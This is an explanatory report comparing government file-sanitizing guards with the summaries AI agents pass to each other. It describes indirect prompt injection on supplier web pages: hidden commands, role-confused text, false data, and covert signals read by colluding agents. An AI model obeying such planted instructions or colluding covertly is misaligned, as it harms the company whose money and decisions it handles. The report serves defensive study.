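# Sanitizing natural language as it crosses trust boundaries between AI agents

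## What crosses the boundary when one AI agent writes to another?

An AI agent is a language model that reads material, calls tools and takes actions towards a goal. Agents often work in groups, and when one has read something another needs, it usually passes on a summary or paraphrase instead of the original. Some of the original material comes from strangers, who may have written it to manipulate any machine that reads it. Sanitizing natural language means changing text before it reaches a more trusted system, to keep it from manipulating that system.

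Governments also sanitize files. A cross-domain guard checks and filters every item that passes between networks of different security levels, and content disarm and reconstruction builds a new file from only the parts of the original known to be needed. Summarizing seems roughly equivalent for prose, since it also replaces the original with new text, but it is much less clear whether it protects as well.

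### Why agents summarize for each other

*Effective context engineering for AI agents*, a developer guide from the AI company Anthropic, defines agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop", where an LLM is a large language model. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop. A developer writes a system prompt, which describes the agent's job and its tools, and a user adds a request. The model reads both and either answers or calls a tool, such as a web browser. The surrounding software runs the tool and adds the output to the context, which is all the text the model receives as input at that step. The model then reads the whole context again and either answers or calls another tool.

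The context therefore grows with every step. Models can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and according to Anthropic, their recall of the context gets worse as it lengthens, well before it reaches that limit. Rereading a long history also costs money each time. To limit this growth, developers have models write shorter versions of what they have read, in roughly three ways.

A lead agent can send out subagents, each of which may work through tens of thousands of tokens (words or pieces of words) and return a summary of 1,000 to 2,000. When an agent runs short of room for its history, it can summarize that history and continue from the summary. *Persistent Context Graphs for Efficient Memory Compaction in LLM Agents* (Yang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the default in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The model writes a handoff summary for the agent or later instance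 of itself that will continue the work, while the software keeps the user's earlier instructions. Agents can also leave notes in a shared memory, where the notes can reach agents that the writer never addressed. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports on 1,000 agents that produced a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, using one database to claim tasks, share notes and log finished work.

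All of this is done for efficiency, not security. Anthropic advises developers to tune a summarizing prompt first to capture every relevant piece of information, then to trim the excess. This is sensible for getting work done, but it also gives an attacker's text a good chance of making it into the summary if it looks relevant.

### A supplier, a researcher and a buyer

A trust boundary is the point where text from a less trusted source reaches a system with more authority or more sensitive data. Some boundaries lie between people. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) lists products in which agents working for different users already interact, including a DoorDash tool that lets several people's agents add to one group order. Other boundaries lie within a single company, and this report uses one of those as its example from here on.

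Suppose a company runs two agents. A research agent reads suppliers' web pages and writes a summary of each. A purchasing agent reads the summaries and can spend the company's money. Each supplier controls only its own web page.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C passes on the rule that a model's privileges should drop to the level of whichever party's text it is processing. The company appears to follow this rule, since the research agent reads strangers' pages and has no access to money. But the purchasing agent reads text derived from those pages. If the supplier's influence survives the summary, the company has broken the rule without noticing.

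Restricting which parties may message each other does not help much here. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) models a system in which each agent has a trust boundary that determines which other agents may message it. The supplier would not be among an agent's permitted senders, but its words could still arrive inside a message from an agent that is. *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (2026) uses the term implicit trust for this weakness, in which an agent may accept another agent's summary without checking what authority supports it. Security engineers call the resulting failure a confused deputy problem, in which an unprivileged party tricks a privileged program into acting on that party's behalf.

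Several steps still separate the supplier's page from a payment. In *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) distinguish these steps using the example of a $100 expense claim that nobody has approved. An agent may deliver a message saying the claim is approved, but delivering it doesn't give the agent authority to approve anything. Even with a valid approval, no money moves until an agent requests the payment and the payment tool accepts the request.

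Their experiments also give an early hint about rewriting. When the final message stayed fixed and only its route between agents varied, none of 27 comparisons showed a large effect (ten percentage points or more). When the agents along the way could rewrite the message, ten of 27 comparisons did. The direction of the effect depended on the model. In one setting, one route led to 33.3 points fewer wrongful actions than another with GPT-5.4, but 6.7 points more with Llama 4 Maverick. Route and wording changed together in those runs, and no large effect held up in three of the four models, so this is weak evidence about rewriting itself. Still, it counts against assuming that an extra agent in the chain makes things safer.

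### Why a model cannot simply ignore the supplier's instructions

Prompt injection is text placed in material an agent reads so that the agent follows the writer's aims instead of its user's. *GreyZone* (2026) emphasizes that this text tries to redirect the agent but has no authority to instruct it. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the direct form, in which a user types the malicious text, from the indirect form, in which an outsider plants it in an email or a web page that the model later retrieves. The supplier's page is an example of the indirect form.

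Prompt injection is named after SQL injection, an older attack on databases, and David C thinks the resemblance misleads people. In SQL injection, an attacker types a fragment of SQL, a language for querying databases, into a form on a website, and the database runs it as a command. Programmers can stop this completely by using "parameterised" queries, which keep commands separate from values. A language model has no such separation, since it receives one run of text and predicts the next token. David C gives the example of a recruiter's system that asks a model to score a CV in which the candidate has hidden a sentence telling the model to approve it. The model receives both instructions as the same kind of text. David C concludes that models are "inherently confusable" deputies and that developers may never fully eliminate the problem.

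Developers wrap text in role tags, which label it as the system prompt, the user's words, the model's own reasoning or tool output, and they train models to give each role a different weight. For *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) trained probes, simple classifiers that read from a model's internal state which role it assigns to a piece of text. They trained the probes on identical passages under different tags, so the probes could learn only the effect of the tag. Yet when the researchers put text written in one role's style under another role's tag, the probes mostly classified it by its style. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, attacks succeeded 2% of the time where this role confusion was lowest and 70% where it was highest.

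One of their results applies directly to summaries. They forged text that imitated a model's own reasoning, then used another model to rephrase it, keeping the argument but removing the characteristic style. The attack's success rate fell from 61% to 10%. Rewording can therefore weaken an attack considerably when it relies on how the text sounds. Summarizing may protect the purchasing agent less, though, because a summarizer replaces the supplier's style with its own, and the purchasing agent may well trust the voice of a fellow agent more than that of a web page.

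### Four things the supplier can put on the page

"Adversarial influence" covers several quite different things, and a method that removes one of them may leave another untouched. On the supplier's page it could be any of these:

1. An exact string: characters that work only in precisely the form the attacker gave them, including text that human visitors cannot see.
2. An instruction in plain language, directing any agent that reads the page to order from this supplier.
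3. A false or slanted claim, such as a delivery time of three days when the truth is three weeks, or a comparison that leaves out every cheaper rival.
4. A covert signal: an innocent-looking feature, such as the order in which the page lists its products, that carries a message to a reader who knows the code.

Exact strings should be the easiest to destroy, since almost any rewriting alters the characters. Security Boulevard's *The Web Is Full of Traps* (2026), which sets out a classification by researchers at Google DeepMind, mentions commands hidden in a page's comments, style sheets and metadata. A summary loses the page structure that hid these commands, but it may keep their words. If the research agent reads the page's underlying code, a hidden sentence enters its context as an ordinary instruction.

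An instruction can survive summarizing because it works through its meaning, which a summarizer is supposed to preserve. It can do damage if the research agent includes it in the summary that the purchasing agent reads, or obeys it while writing that summary.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Is Your Agent Serving?*, tested something close to the second possibility. Their attacker was a provider who controlled only the content attached to its own product, altered no facts about any product and knew nothing about the user. The content directed the user's assistant to favour the product, connect it to what the assistant knew of the user's needs, and offer help with the next steps. With GPT-5 as the assistant, simulated users chose the provider's product more often than with neutral content in all 18 combinations of test environment and user model. The average gains in the three environments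 were 77.4, 47.0 and 33.7 percentage points. Real buyers may be harder to persuade than simulated ones.

The influence ended up as a relevant, personalized recommendation that could be accurate in every detail. If the two-agent company's research agent were steered this way, its summary would be slanted but contain no instructions, so a search for commands would find nothing.

Claims are harder still, because the research agent's job is to report them. A summary that left out the supplier's delivery time would be useless, and the research agent usually cannot tell whether the figure is true. Summaries also introduce errors even without an attacker. The worst claims are those about where information comes from. Choi and colleagues studied planted text that a model mistakes for trusted data, such as the record of who wrote a comment. The agent continues the user's task but relies on the attacker's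 facts. The strongest defences they tested kept outside text from passing as an instruction, which this attack does not require. Against those defences, injected instructions succeeded in at most 0.7% of attempts, while this kind of false data succeeded in up to 50%.

A covert signal passes information through a feature not meant to carry it, a route engineers call a covert channel. The text itself doesn't have to be false or even odd. The signal needs a receiver that can read it. An honest purchasing agent that doesn't know the code will see only a list of products, so the signal usually does no harm. It becomes dangerous if the attacker has already influenced the purchasing agent another way, such as through a corrupted entry in its long-term memory, or if the two agents are cooperating against the company.

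### Keeping influence out and keeping secrets in

All four threaten integrity, the property that outsiders cannot improperly change what a system believes or does. Confidentiality is the property that secrets stay inside. Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues (2025), in *Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks*, treat the two as separate problems with separate remedies. For outgoing messages, they reduce personal details to what the task requires, for example by replacing a home address with "departing from the Paris area". For incoming messages, their concerns are selective framing, false urgency, misleading claims and attempts to make the assistant misuse its tools. In the purchasing example, confidentiality fails if the supplier learns the company's maximum price, and integrity fails if the supplier influences the order.

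Sanitizing incoming text mainly protects integrity, which is the focus of most of what follows. In practice, a breach of integrity can also lead to a breach of confidentiality. In the main attack that Shi and colleagues model, an instruction arrives by email and makes the model send out the user's private data through a tool call. They also tested attacks that make a model carry out financial transactions, which is closer to the supplier's purpose.

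### How experiments keep score

The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attacked runs in which the attacker's goal is achieved. Shi and colleagues score each run with a program that returns 1 if the model's output contains the attacker's intended tool call in the correct format, and 0 otherwise. Over N runs with scores A₁ to A_N, the rate is

ASR = (A₁ + A₂ + … + A_N) / N.

This measure works for an instruction, which the agent either carries out or does not, but it works poorly for a slanted claim, because the purchasing agent might have chosen that supplier anyway. To account for this, Wang and colleagues ran every task a second time with neutral content and reported the difference. For false material, *How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?* (2026) measures the share of an agent's verdicts that are wrong, so an agent that admits it does not know is not counted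 as misled.

The attack success rate also depends on whether the experimenter counts requests or completed actions. In trials where an approval was invalid, Zhu and colleagues found that two models still requested the protected action 52.1% and 54.2% of the time, but the tool at the end of the chain checked the approvals and carried out none of the requests.

A low attack success rate means little unless we also know the system's utility, the share of legitimate tasks it completes with the defence in place. A sanitizer that deleted every summary would stop every attack, but it would also prevent the company from buying anything.

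The last distinction is between static and adaptive attacks. An attacker writes a static attack without considering the defence it will meet, and adjusts an adaptive attack to get past that defence. Shi and colleagues found that small changes to an attack could defeat many defences that had done well on a fixed test set. A real supplier can easily make such changes by running its own page through a commercial model, reading the summary, and editing the page until the summary says what the supplier wants. The success rate of static attacks is therefore best taken as a lower limit on what a determined attacker would achieve.

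Comparing success rates between prompt injection studies is risky. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) points out that the studies use different agents, attacks and definitions of success. *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, for example, ran each attack on three models and reported the highest of the three rates, where another study might have reported the average. It is safer to compare the rates with and without a defence within a single study.

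## How do guards and content reconstruction clean a file?

Governments divide their computers into security domains, each a group of systems under one authority and one security policy. A ministry might have one network connected to the internet and another for information classified SECRET. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2019) calls the more trusted of two domains the high side and the less trusted one the low side.

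Connecting the two is dangerous in both directions. Someone on the low side may send malicious software up, and someone on the high side may leak secrets down, deliberately or by mistake. The malicious software can also collect secrets and send them back down. The simplest protection is an air gap, meaning no connection at all. But people on the high side still need documents from outside, so they carry them in on memory sticks, and attackers have crossed air gaps this way.

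A guard is a permanent connection that blocks everything by default and passes only what fits rules written in advance. According to Adam (2024), in the US Department of Defense briefing *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions (CDS)*, a firewall connects networks of the same security level and closes routes between them, while a guard opens routes that are normally closed. A guard is usually part of a cross domain solution, which also includes logging, access control and staff procedures. *Cross domain approach and architecture* (2026), from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warns against thinking of the whole solution as a single box that eliminates risk.

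### A brochure on its way through

Suppose a supplier emails a PDF product brochure to a ministry whose buyers work on a classified network. The visible pages are ordinary, but the file also contains a script that exploits a flaw in the buyers' PDF viewer, and only the attacker knows about the flaw so far. The order of steps varies between guards, but the brochure would go through something like the following.

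First, the guard receives the supplier's data, closes the connection and later opens a new one on the other side. Engineers call this a protocol break. It protects the high side from attacks that use malformed network traffic rather than the file itself, because none of the original traffic gets through. The Australian Cyber Security Centre gives the example of data that arrives over TCP, in which both computers send acknowledgements, and leaves over UDP, which needs no reply. The guard also checks that the data came from an expected source.

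Next, the guard works out what kind of file it has. GCSB, the New Zealand agency that publishes the government's security manual, tells departments to limit strictly which file types they transfer. It also requires those with classified systems to block all executables and active content, meaning anything in a file that can run as a program. Many formats that look static allow active content, so the guard often can't rule it out from the file type alone. Identifying the type precisely can also require reading beyond the start of the file. A PDF begins with a version number, but a second entry deeper in the file may give a different one, according to *Hidden Data and Metadata in Adobe PDF Files* (2008), a guide from the US National Security Agency. If the file is an archive or has other files embedded in it, the guard has to extract each of them and repeat the process from the start.

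Then the guard parses the file, which means working out its structure. A PDF has four main parts. The header gives the version, and the body holds the objects that make up the document, such as text, images and fonts. A cross-reference table lists where each object begins, and a trailer gives the location of that table. The sixth edition of the PDF specification is 1,310 pages long, and many developers have written software that follows it imperfectly. Adobe's viewer therefore repairs some damaged or malformed files as it opens them, which is convenient for users. But if the guard and the viewer interpret a malformed file differently, the viewer could find a script that the guard missed.

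The guard can then run filters on the parts. For incoming files, these include antivirus software, which scans for known malicious code, and often content disarm and reconstruction (CDR). For outgoing files, the filters check for secrets. The Australian Cyber Security Centre expects each direction to have its own arrangement of filters, because imports mainly threaten the high side's integrity, while exports mainly threaten its confidentiality.

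After filtering, the guard compares the result with a schema, a formal description of what a permitted file may contain, and blocks any file that fails. For data that staff import by hand, the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026), in its manual for government systems, requires quarantine until someone has reviewed the failure. The Centre also lists a principle it calls opaque operation, under which the sender should learn nothing useful from a failure. This makes an attack harder to adapt, because the sender cannot test and revise a file as it could a web page meant for a commercial model.

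Finally, the brochure crosses a one-way link, or data diode, which is typically an optical fibre with a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other. NCC Group's *Private sector cyber resilience and the role of data diodes* (2016) explains that the assurance comes from removing the physical path back. Even an attacker who fully controls the software on the high side cannot use the link to send secrets out. If the ministry also wants to send files out, it needs a second path with its own diode and filters. Some designs place the filters in their own zone between two diodes, an arrangement known as a diode sandwich.

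A diode controls only the direction in which data flows, so a malicious brochure crosses it as easily as a harmless one. Protection against the script has to come from what the guard did to the file.

### Taking the PDF apart and building another

The Australian Cyber Security Centre defines CDR as taking a file apart, removing every element that does not conform to the specification for its type, and rebuilding a clean version. A tool that followed this definition literally would not protect the ministry, because the PDF specification permits scripts and the tool would leave any well-formed script in the file.

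A stricter version keeps only what the reader needs. KuppingerCole's *Deep Secure Content Threat Removal Platform*, an analyst's note on one commercial product, describes a program that extracts the useful business information, discards the rest and builds a new file. The NSA's guide to cleaning PDFs comes close to this, although its purpose is to stop officials from publishing hidden data by accident. It identifies eleven areas of risk, including scripts, attached files, hidden layers, reviewers' comments and data that nothing else in the file refers to. Its procedure produces a static document with no interactive content.

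For the brochure, a strict program would start from the catalog, the object at the root of a PDF, and follow references from there to the pages and from the pages to their contents. It might treat the parts like this:

| Part of the brochure | What the program does |
|---|---|
| Text on the pages | Copies the characters and their positions into new page objects |
| Photographs | Decodes each into a grid of colour values, then encodes the grid as a new image |
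| Embedded fonts | Substitutes trusted fonts of its own |
| Script | Leaves it out |
| Attached files | Leaves them out, or takes each apart separately |
| Author's name, comments, superseded versions of pages | Leaves them out |
| Data that nothing refers to | Never reaches it |
| Cross-reference table and trailer | Writes new ones |

The replacement extends even to the cross-reference table, shown in the last row. Each entry in that table gives an object's position as a ten-digit count of bytes from the start of the file. The objects begin in different places in the new file, so the old table would be useless even if it were harmless.

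At no point did the program have to recognize the script as an attack. To see why this works for attacks in general, write x for the incoming file, E for the extraction step and R for the rebuilding step. The ministry receives

output = R(E(x)).

Let S be the set of everything the extracted form can express, which here means characters with positions and grids of colours. Whatever x was, E(x) belongs to S, so the output is one of the files R can build from S. Engineers can ask in advance whether any of those files could harm a PDF viewer, which requires detailed knowledge of the output but no knowledge of the attacker.

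By contrast, a scanner for known threats has a list B of malicious patterns and passes x if it finds none of them. It protects only against what is on the list, which doesn't include exploits that nobody has seen before. This matters a great deal for guards because the NCSC intends its guidance for organizations whose attackers can develop or buy exploits for unknown flaws and chain them together.

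An exploit can also sit in a part that the program keeps. For example, a photograph might contain malformed data that makes the viewer's image decoder misbehave. The program can decode the photograph to colours and encode them again, producing a picture that looks much the same but has different bytes, without the malformed ones. The Australian Cyber Security Centre describes the new file as semantically equivalent to the old one but syntactically different. It considers this kind of neutralization more effective than traditional malware detection where possible, but recommends using both.

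A scanner fails by letting through unknown threats, while CDR more often fails by removing something the user wanted. The NSA procedure removes fillable forms, 3D content, layers and embedded media, and users who need any of these have to accept additional risk. A buyer who receives an order form with the calculations missing may well bypass CDR by asking a colleague to bring in the original on a memory stick.

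The published case for this approach comes from Simon Wiseman, a government security researcher who became chief technology officer of Deep-Secure, the company behind the product that KuppingerCole describes. *Content security through transformation* (Wiseman, 2017) presents it to a professional readership, and in a magazine article Wiseman calls transformation the only way to defeat all content threats, including undetectable ones, without having to identify them. The central point is right and follows from the formula, but the article's promise of content that is "100% threat free" is too strong. The formula guarantees only that the output comes from a certain set, which may contain harmful things. That guarantee also depends on E working as designed, even while it reads a file that an attacker wrote.

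### Transform, then verify

That assumption is a serious weakness. E has to handle a format with a 1,310-page specification, including all its compression methods and malformed variants, and a program that complicated probably has flaws. Everfox, a company that sells guards, makes this point about PDF checkers. An attacker might use a flaw in how the checker handles invalid data to take control of the checker and reach the rest of the network.

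The NCSC responded with its pattern for safely importing data, which Glasswall's *Boost your Hardsec deployments with turbocharged, zero-trust CDR file protection* summarizes as "transform and verify". A complex component does the dangerous job of reading the original file and converts it into a very simple format. A small, independent component then checks that what it receives is in that format. Only data that passes the check reaches the high side, where another program can build a normal file from it.

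The value of the split depends on how simple the intermediate format is. For a photograph, suppose the format consists of a width w and a height h, two bytes each, followed by three bytes for the colour of every pixel. A valid file is then exactly

4 + 3 × w × h

bytes long. An image 800 pixels wide and 600 high takes 1,440,004 bytes. The verifier reads w and h, confirms that they are within the permitted limits, and confirms that the length is right. There is nothing else to check, because every possible value of every remaining byte is a legitimate colour. A programmer could write this in a few lines, and a reviewer could examine every case it handles. Nobody could do the same for a PDF parser.

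Suppose the attacker takes full control of the transformer. They can make it send any picture, but not a script, because a script put into this format would be only a picture of coloured dots. The ministry therefore no longer has to trust the transformer, its most exposed component, to keep malicious code out, but it still has to trust it to report the picture correctly. A captured transformer could change the price in the photograph, and the verifier would pass the altered picture because it would still fit the format.

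The verifier is small enough that designers can build it as a circuit. Glasswall uses field-programmable gate arrays, chips whose circuits an engineer configures for one task. Such a chip can check data without an operating system that an attacker could take over. Complicated data is hard to check this way, so it matters more that the transformer simplifies the data first.

The Australian Cyber Security Centre says that a security policy must consider both the format of the data and the information it carries, so a verifier may have to check meaning, in a narrow sense, as well as syntax. If a message has a field for a delivery date, a syntax check confirms that the field is formatted as a date. A check of meaning might confirm that the date exists and is in the future, but neither check can confirm that the goods will arrive that day.

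Digital Watch's *NCSC publishes new cross-domain architecture guidance* reports that the NCSC is deprecating its original import and export patterns and will replace them over time. Osborne Clarke's *Cyber security* (2026), a law firm's summary, adds that six new design principles replace the centre's earlier ones for new architectures. The new guidance treats cross domain security as a pipeline of functions that each add confidence in the data. Splitting a complex transformer from a simple verifier seems to fit that description well, and the reasons for the split have not changed.

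American practice has long depended on specifying formats one at a time. The NSA has published separate guides to inspecting and sanitizing formats including JPEG images (2012), email (2014), GIF images (2015), TIFF images (2017) and PNG images (2018). This work is slow, but it is possible because each format has a written specification that an engineer can go through part by part. The NSA also published a 2018 paper on the security risks of Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every written character. Text therefore has a specification for its characters, but none for what a sentence may mean.

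### The words come through

When the brochure reaches the buyers, the script is gone and every sentence the supplier wrote is still there. This is deliberate, and a CDR program that changed the supplier's claims would be defective. The NSA guide expressly excludes removing visible content, which it treats as a separate task called redaction.

S includes every possible sequence of characters, so R can build a brochure with a false delivery time, or one with a paragraph instructing any AI agent that reads it to place an order. The guarantee holds for both files but doesn't protect against the false claim or the instruction. A summary has the same problem, because the new text that replaces the supplier's can also contain anything.

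Guard designers can accept this limit when the output goes to a PDF viewer or a human buyer. The viewer displays a sentence without acting on it. The buyer may believe a false sentence, but knows that a supplier wrote it and can ask for proof. A purchasing agent has neither safeguard, because it takes its instructions and its reading material in the same form. Whether content is active depends on what reads it. CDR removes scripts, which are active for a PDF viewer, but preserves sentences, which can be active for a language model.

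Invisible text is a partial exception. The NSA lists obscured text as an area of risk, and white letters on a white page are an easy way to give a machine instructions without its owner noticing. A program that copies characters from the old file to the new one may copy these letters too. A program that turns each page into a picture would lose them, at least where they match the background exactly. Choosing a smaller S can therefore remove instructions that people cannot see, but not visible ones.

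### What guards do about prose

Guards do pass documents full of ordinary prose, but most of the methods their operators use to handle that prose are meant to stop secrets from leaving rather than manipulation from entering.

The crudest method, which operators call dirty word filtering, uses a list of forbidden words, such as the names of secret projects. If an outgoing document contains a listed word, the guard can block it or refer it to a person. This helps prevent careless leaks, but the Australian Cyber Security Centre warns that it will not stop deliberate ones by itself. An insider can use a different word, and there are effectively unlimited ways to hide data inside something innocent. The centre thinks a guard handling complex data can only reduce how much these covert channels can carry.

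A word list would probably do even worse against incoming manipulation. It can include a secret project's name, which rarely appears in innocent documents. But a false claim that goods will arrive in three days contains only words the buyer expects to see, and the words would be the same if the claim were true.

Guards can also check labels. In a fixed-format message, one field gives the classification, and the guard compares it with what the destination may hold. A program can do this quickly and without interpreting any prose. But because the guard checks only the label, a secret paragraph that an officer has marked as unclassified will pass. According to the Australian Cyber Security Centre, labels are also difficult to manage in systems that store information of several classifications together, because someone has to maintain the integrity and origin of every label for as long as the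 information exists. And a classification label indicates only who may read a statement, not whether the statement is true or what a reader may do because of it.

The remaining check is human review. The Australian Cyber Security Centre says that a trustworthy person, such as the chief information security officer or a delegate, should review and authorize data before it leaves a SECRET or TOP SECRET system. Similarly, New Zealand's GCSB (2025) requires departments to keep a strictly limited list of "trusted sources", the staff who may approve a transfer, and to give them security clearances where necessary. Human review is the only one of these checks that deals with what the text means. A reviewer who knows the subject can notice that a harmless-looking paragraph reveals the location of a ship, or that a supplier's delivery time is implausible.

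The Australian Cyber Security Centre says that human reviewers are unreliable at finding hidden content without technical help, and that they can get worse as the data becomes longer or more frequent. It wants the reviewing system to reveal hidden content, and the reviewer to know the material well enough to vouch for it. Agents that send each other summaries of a thousand words or more, many times an hour, produce the kind of long, frequent messages that people review badly.

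Guards work best when the data they check contains no prose. The Australian Cyber Security Centre advises limiting the types of data that a guard accepts, because confidence in the checks falls as the data becomes more complex. Its first example of using a cross domain solution is to transfer fixed-format messages between government and military systems. *Learn About Cross Domain Solutions*, from the vendor Owl Cyber Defense, also separates structured content, which goes through a straight sequence of filters, from unstructured content, which needs different treatment. Adam's first questions to a department considering a guard include whether it has the specifications for its protocols and data formats. A department that wants to pass free text has a specification for the characters, but not for what the sentences may lead a reader to do.

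## What does accrediting a guard establish?

A government accredits a guard before connecting it to a classified network. In the United States, accreditation establishes that testers looked for flaws in a particular version of the guard, set up in a particular way for particular data, and that an official who knew their findings judged the remaining risk acceptable. It does not establish that the guard has no flaws, or that anyone should believe the documents that come through it.

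American officials used to call the process "certification and accreditation", but now prefer "assessment and authorization". According to Loughry's Oxford thesis, *Security Test and Evaluation of Cross Domain Systems* (2014), they changed the name because the old one sounded final and misled people into thinking they could simply move an accredited system somewhere else.

### From a request to a signature

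Suppose a US military buying office wants suppliers' PDF brochures to reach its classified network. The requirements for its guard come from the National Cross Domain Strategy and Management Office, part of the NSA. Adam says the management office has operated since 2017 and formally opened on 15 February 2019. The NSA's public web page *National Cross Domain Strategy & Management Office* lists its tasks, which include writing the security requirements for guards, overseeing the testing programme and researching threats.

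The requirements, known as Raise the Bar, cover how developers design and build guards, how laboratories test them and how agencies deploy them. They apply to every guard that the US government operates or sells to foreign militaries. Green Hills Software, whose operating system runs in one approved guard, says they were first published in 2018. It also says a White House memorandum of January 2022 requires agencies to report their progress towards compliance and any lack of funding that prevents it. Adam says the NSA's office updates the requirements every year, but the Adam briefing of October 2024 still cited version 4.1, dated 11 July 2022. A newer version may exist on the government's own network.

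The buying office first contacts its service's cross domain support office, which considers whether the buyer needs a guard and whether an existing one would do. The Department of Defense's *Cross Domain (CD) Policy* (2015) requires the buyer to choose a guard from an approved list, called the baseline, if one on the list meets the need. It also gives preference to a shared central service over a guard of the buyer's own. The *DISN Connection Process Guide* (2020), from DISA, the agency that runs the department's networks, includes a procedure for requesting an exemption from this preference.

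If no guard on the list is suitable, a developer has to modify one or build a new one. Owl Cyber Defense's *Cross Domain Solution Assessment & Authorization* describes how that guard is then assessed, from a vendor's point of view. The developer first maps the design against the requirements in detail, which often takes many rounds of revision and is typically the longest phase. The NSA's office reviews the design documents before any testing begins. An approved laboratory then confirms that the paperwork and the device are ready, and spends six to nine months testing. The testers check the guard against functional and security criteria, try to break into it, and give it a technical risk rating. A guard that passes can be added to the baseline.

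After a guard passes laboratory testing, the buying office must still have it assessed at the site, connected to the systems it will serve, before anyone can switch it on. The site testers also confirm that the installed configuration is the approved one. When Everfox announced that a new version of its High Speed Guard had completed its latest test, it said this enabled agencies to begin approving the guard for their own environments. Loughry explains that laboratory testing can't replace the site assessment because the laboratory uses a representative set of filtering rules, while the real rules depend on what each site's data owners want to protect.

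The last step is deciding whether to accept the remaining risk. Under Defense Department policy, officials must weigh the need for each flow of information against the risk to every system it affects. Two offices could install the same guard, get the same test results and receive different decisions because one needs the connection more. Under the U.S. Army's *Army Cross Domain Solution Assessment and Authorization Policy* (2024), one senior official authorizes operating the guard and another authorizes connecting it to the network, after two department-level committees have approved. These authorizations expire after three years at most, according to Loughry, and Adam's more recent briefing includes re-accreditation every year.

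British guidance focuses more on the flow of data than on the device. The NCSC addresses it to developers, integrators and risk owners, and expects them to treat cross domain security as part of their wider risk management. Digital Watch reports that the older NCSC principles will remain part of the centre's Principles-Based Assurance approach in the medium term, so they still have a role in testing products. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) publishes an introduction to Australia's principles for technical and non-technical readers, whereas the NSA keeps the detailed requirements of Raise the Bar, the United States equivalent, on a government network.

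### Four requirements for the filters

Vendors summarize the central design requirements as RAIN, which Owl Cyber Defense's *Learn About Commercial Cross Domain Solutions* spells out as redundancy, always-invoking, independent and non-bypassable. The same ideas appear in the public catalogue of security controls from NIST, the US standards agency. A single control calls for "redundant and independent filtering mechanisms for each data type". The catalogue also says that a linear pipeline, in which every item goes through the same filters in a fixed order, makes the filters "non-bypassable and always invoked".

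Redundancy means that more than one filter does the same job. If the buying office's guard has only one filter for photographs and that filter misses a malformed image, the image reaches the classified network. With two filters, the attacker has to get past both.

The second filter helps much less if it is a copy of the first. Let A be the event that the first filter misses a given attack and B the event that the second one does. The chance that both miss it is

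P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A).

Suppose each of two filters misses one attack in 100. If both use the same image library, an attack that gets past the first will almost certainly get past the second, so the pair still misses about one in 100. If their failures are unrelated, the pair misses one in 10,000. NIST therefore counts filters as independent only if they use different code and different supporting libraries, and run as separate processes. Its example is two JPEG filters that use libraries from different vendors.

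Real pairs probably fall between these two figures. Programmers at different companies work from the same specification, and if it is ambiguous, they may misread it in the same way. An attacker who can study both filters will also look for files that both miss. Independent code makes such files rarer, but it can't guarantee that there are none.

A filter must also run on every item, regardless of its label or sender. Otherwise an attacker could disguise a file as one that the guard trusts and skips.

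The remaining requirement is that nothing can bypass the filters. A guard could check every file that arrives through its normal input and still fail this requirement if a maintenance connection leads straight to the other side. Owl Cyber Defense extends the requirement to the data stream, the hardware and the physical surroundings.

A linear pipeline helps with both problems. If each filter receives only what the previous one passed on, and the operating system blocks every other path, a file must go through every filter to reach the exit. NIST warns against parallel designs for a single type of data. In these designs, some component has to choose which filter each file goes to, and an attacker may be able to influence that choice.

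NIST adds several controls for when something goes wrong. The software that coordinates the filters must confirm that each one ran without errors and in the right order. NIST distinguishes between a filter that rejects a file and one that crashes without producing a result. If the guard treated the absence of a rejection as approval, an attacker could get a file through by crashing the filter. Another control covers the program that moves files from one pipeline to the next. This program does no filtering and only confirms that the filtering is complete before it passes a file on. NIST wants it to be as simple as possible, for much the same reason that the verifier in a transform-and-verify design is simple.

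### What testers check

Much of the testing checks whether the guard conforms to its specification. If the specification is that no PDF may leave the guard with a script in it, testers can send in PDFs containing scripts and inspect what comes out. Penetration testers also look for ways in that the specification's writers did not think of.

Testers also need to know how the guard behaves when part of it fails. Loughry mentions a common requirement that a guard shut down automatically when its record storage is full. This is inconvenient for users, but if the guard kept running without records, investigators could not tell what had crossed. Finally, testers check the configuration, because a well-built guard with the wrong rules may pass material that the office meant to block.

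All of these checks compare the guard's behaviour with a written policy, and the policy generally does not cover whether a document is true. If the guard removed the script from a supplier's brochure but passed on a false delivery time unchanged, a tester would record this as correct.

NIST leaves each organization to define what its guard must block. Its examples are malicious code, information that should not leave the source network, and executable code that could harm the destination. A department could also require its guard to block false or manipulative claims, but it would then need a filter that recognizes such claims, and its testers would need a specification of what counts as one.

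Two parts of the process come closer to testing whether a source should be believed. One NIST control requires the guard to identify and authenticate the source of information, which helps investigators trace a harmful file to its sender. But a correctly identified supplier can still lie about its delivery times. According to Owl Cyber Defense, the authorities also consider "data risk" and "partner risk" alongside the guard's technical rating. Partner risk presumably reflects how far they trust the organization at the other end. But they judge the connection as a whole, before most of the documents that will cross it exist.

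The people who accept the risk may not see all of it. A guard connects networks with different owners, and each owner may have its own accreditor. Loughry found that accreditors with different security clearances cannot talk freely to each other, so they may struggle to agree on how much risk remains.

### Why an approval does not travel

An approval applies to a named version because the testers examined only that version. A small change to a program can introduce a flaw anywhere it handles hostile data, so the old test results may no longer apply. The approval can also depend on the software the guard runs on. Green Hills Software says the baseline entry for a guard that the US Navy uses in combat training lists the guard's operating system.

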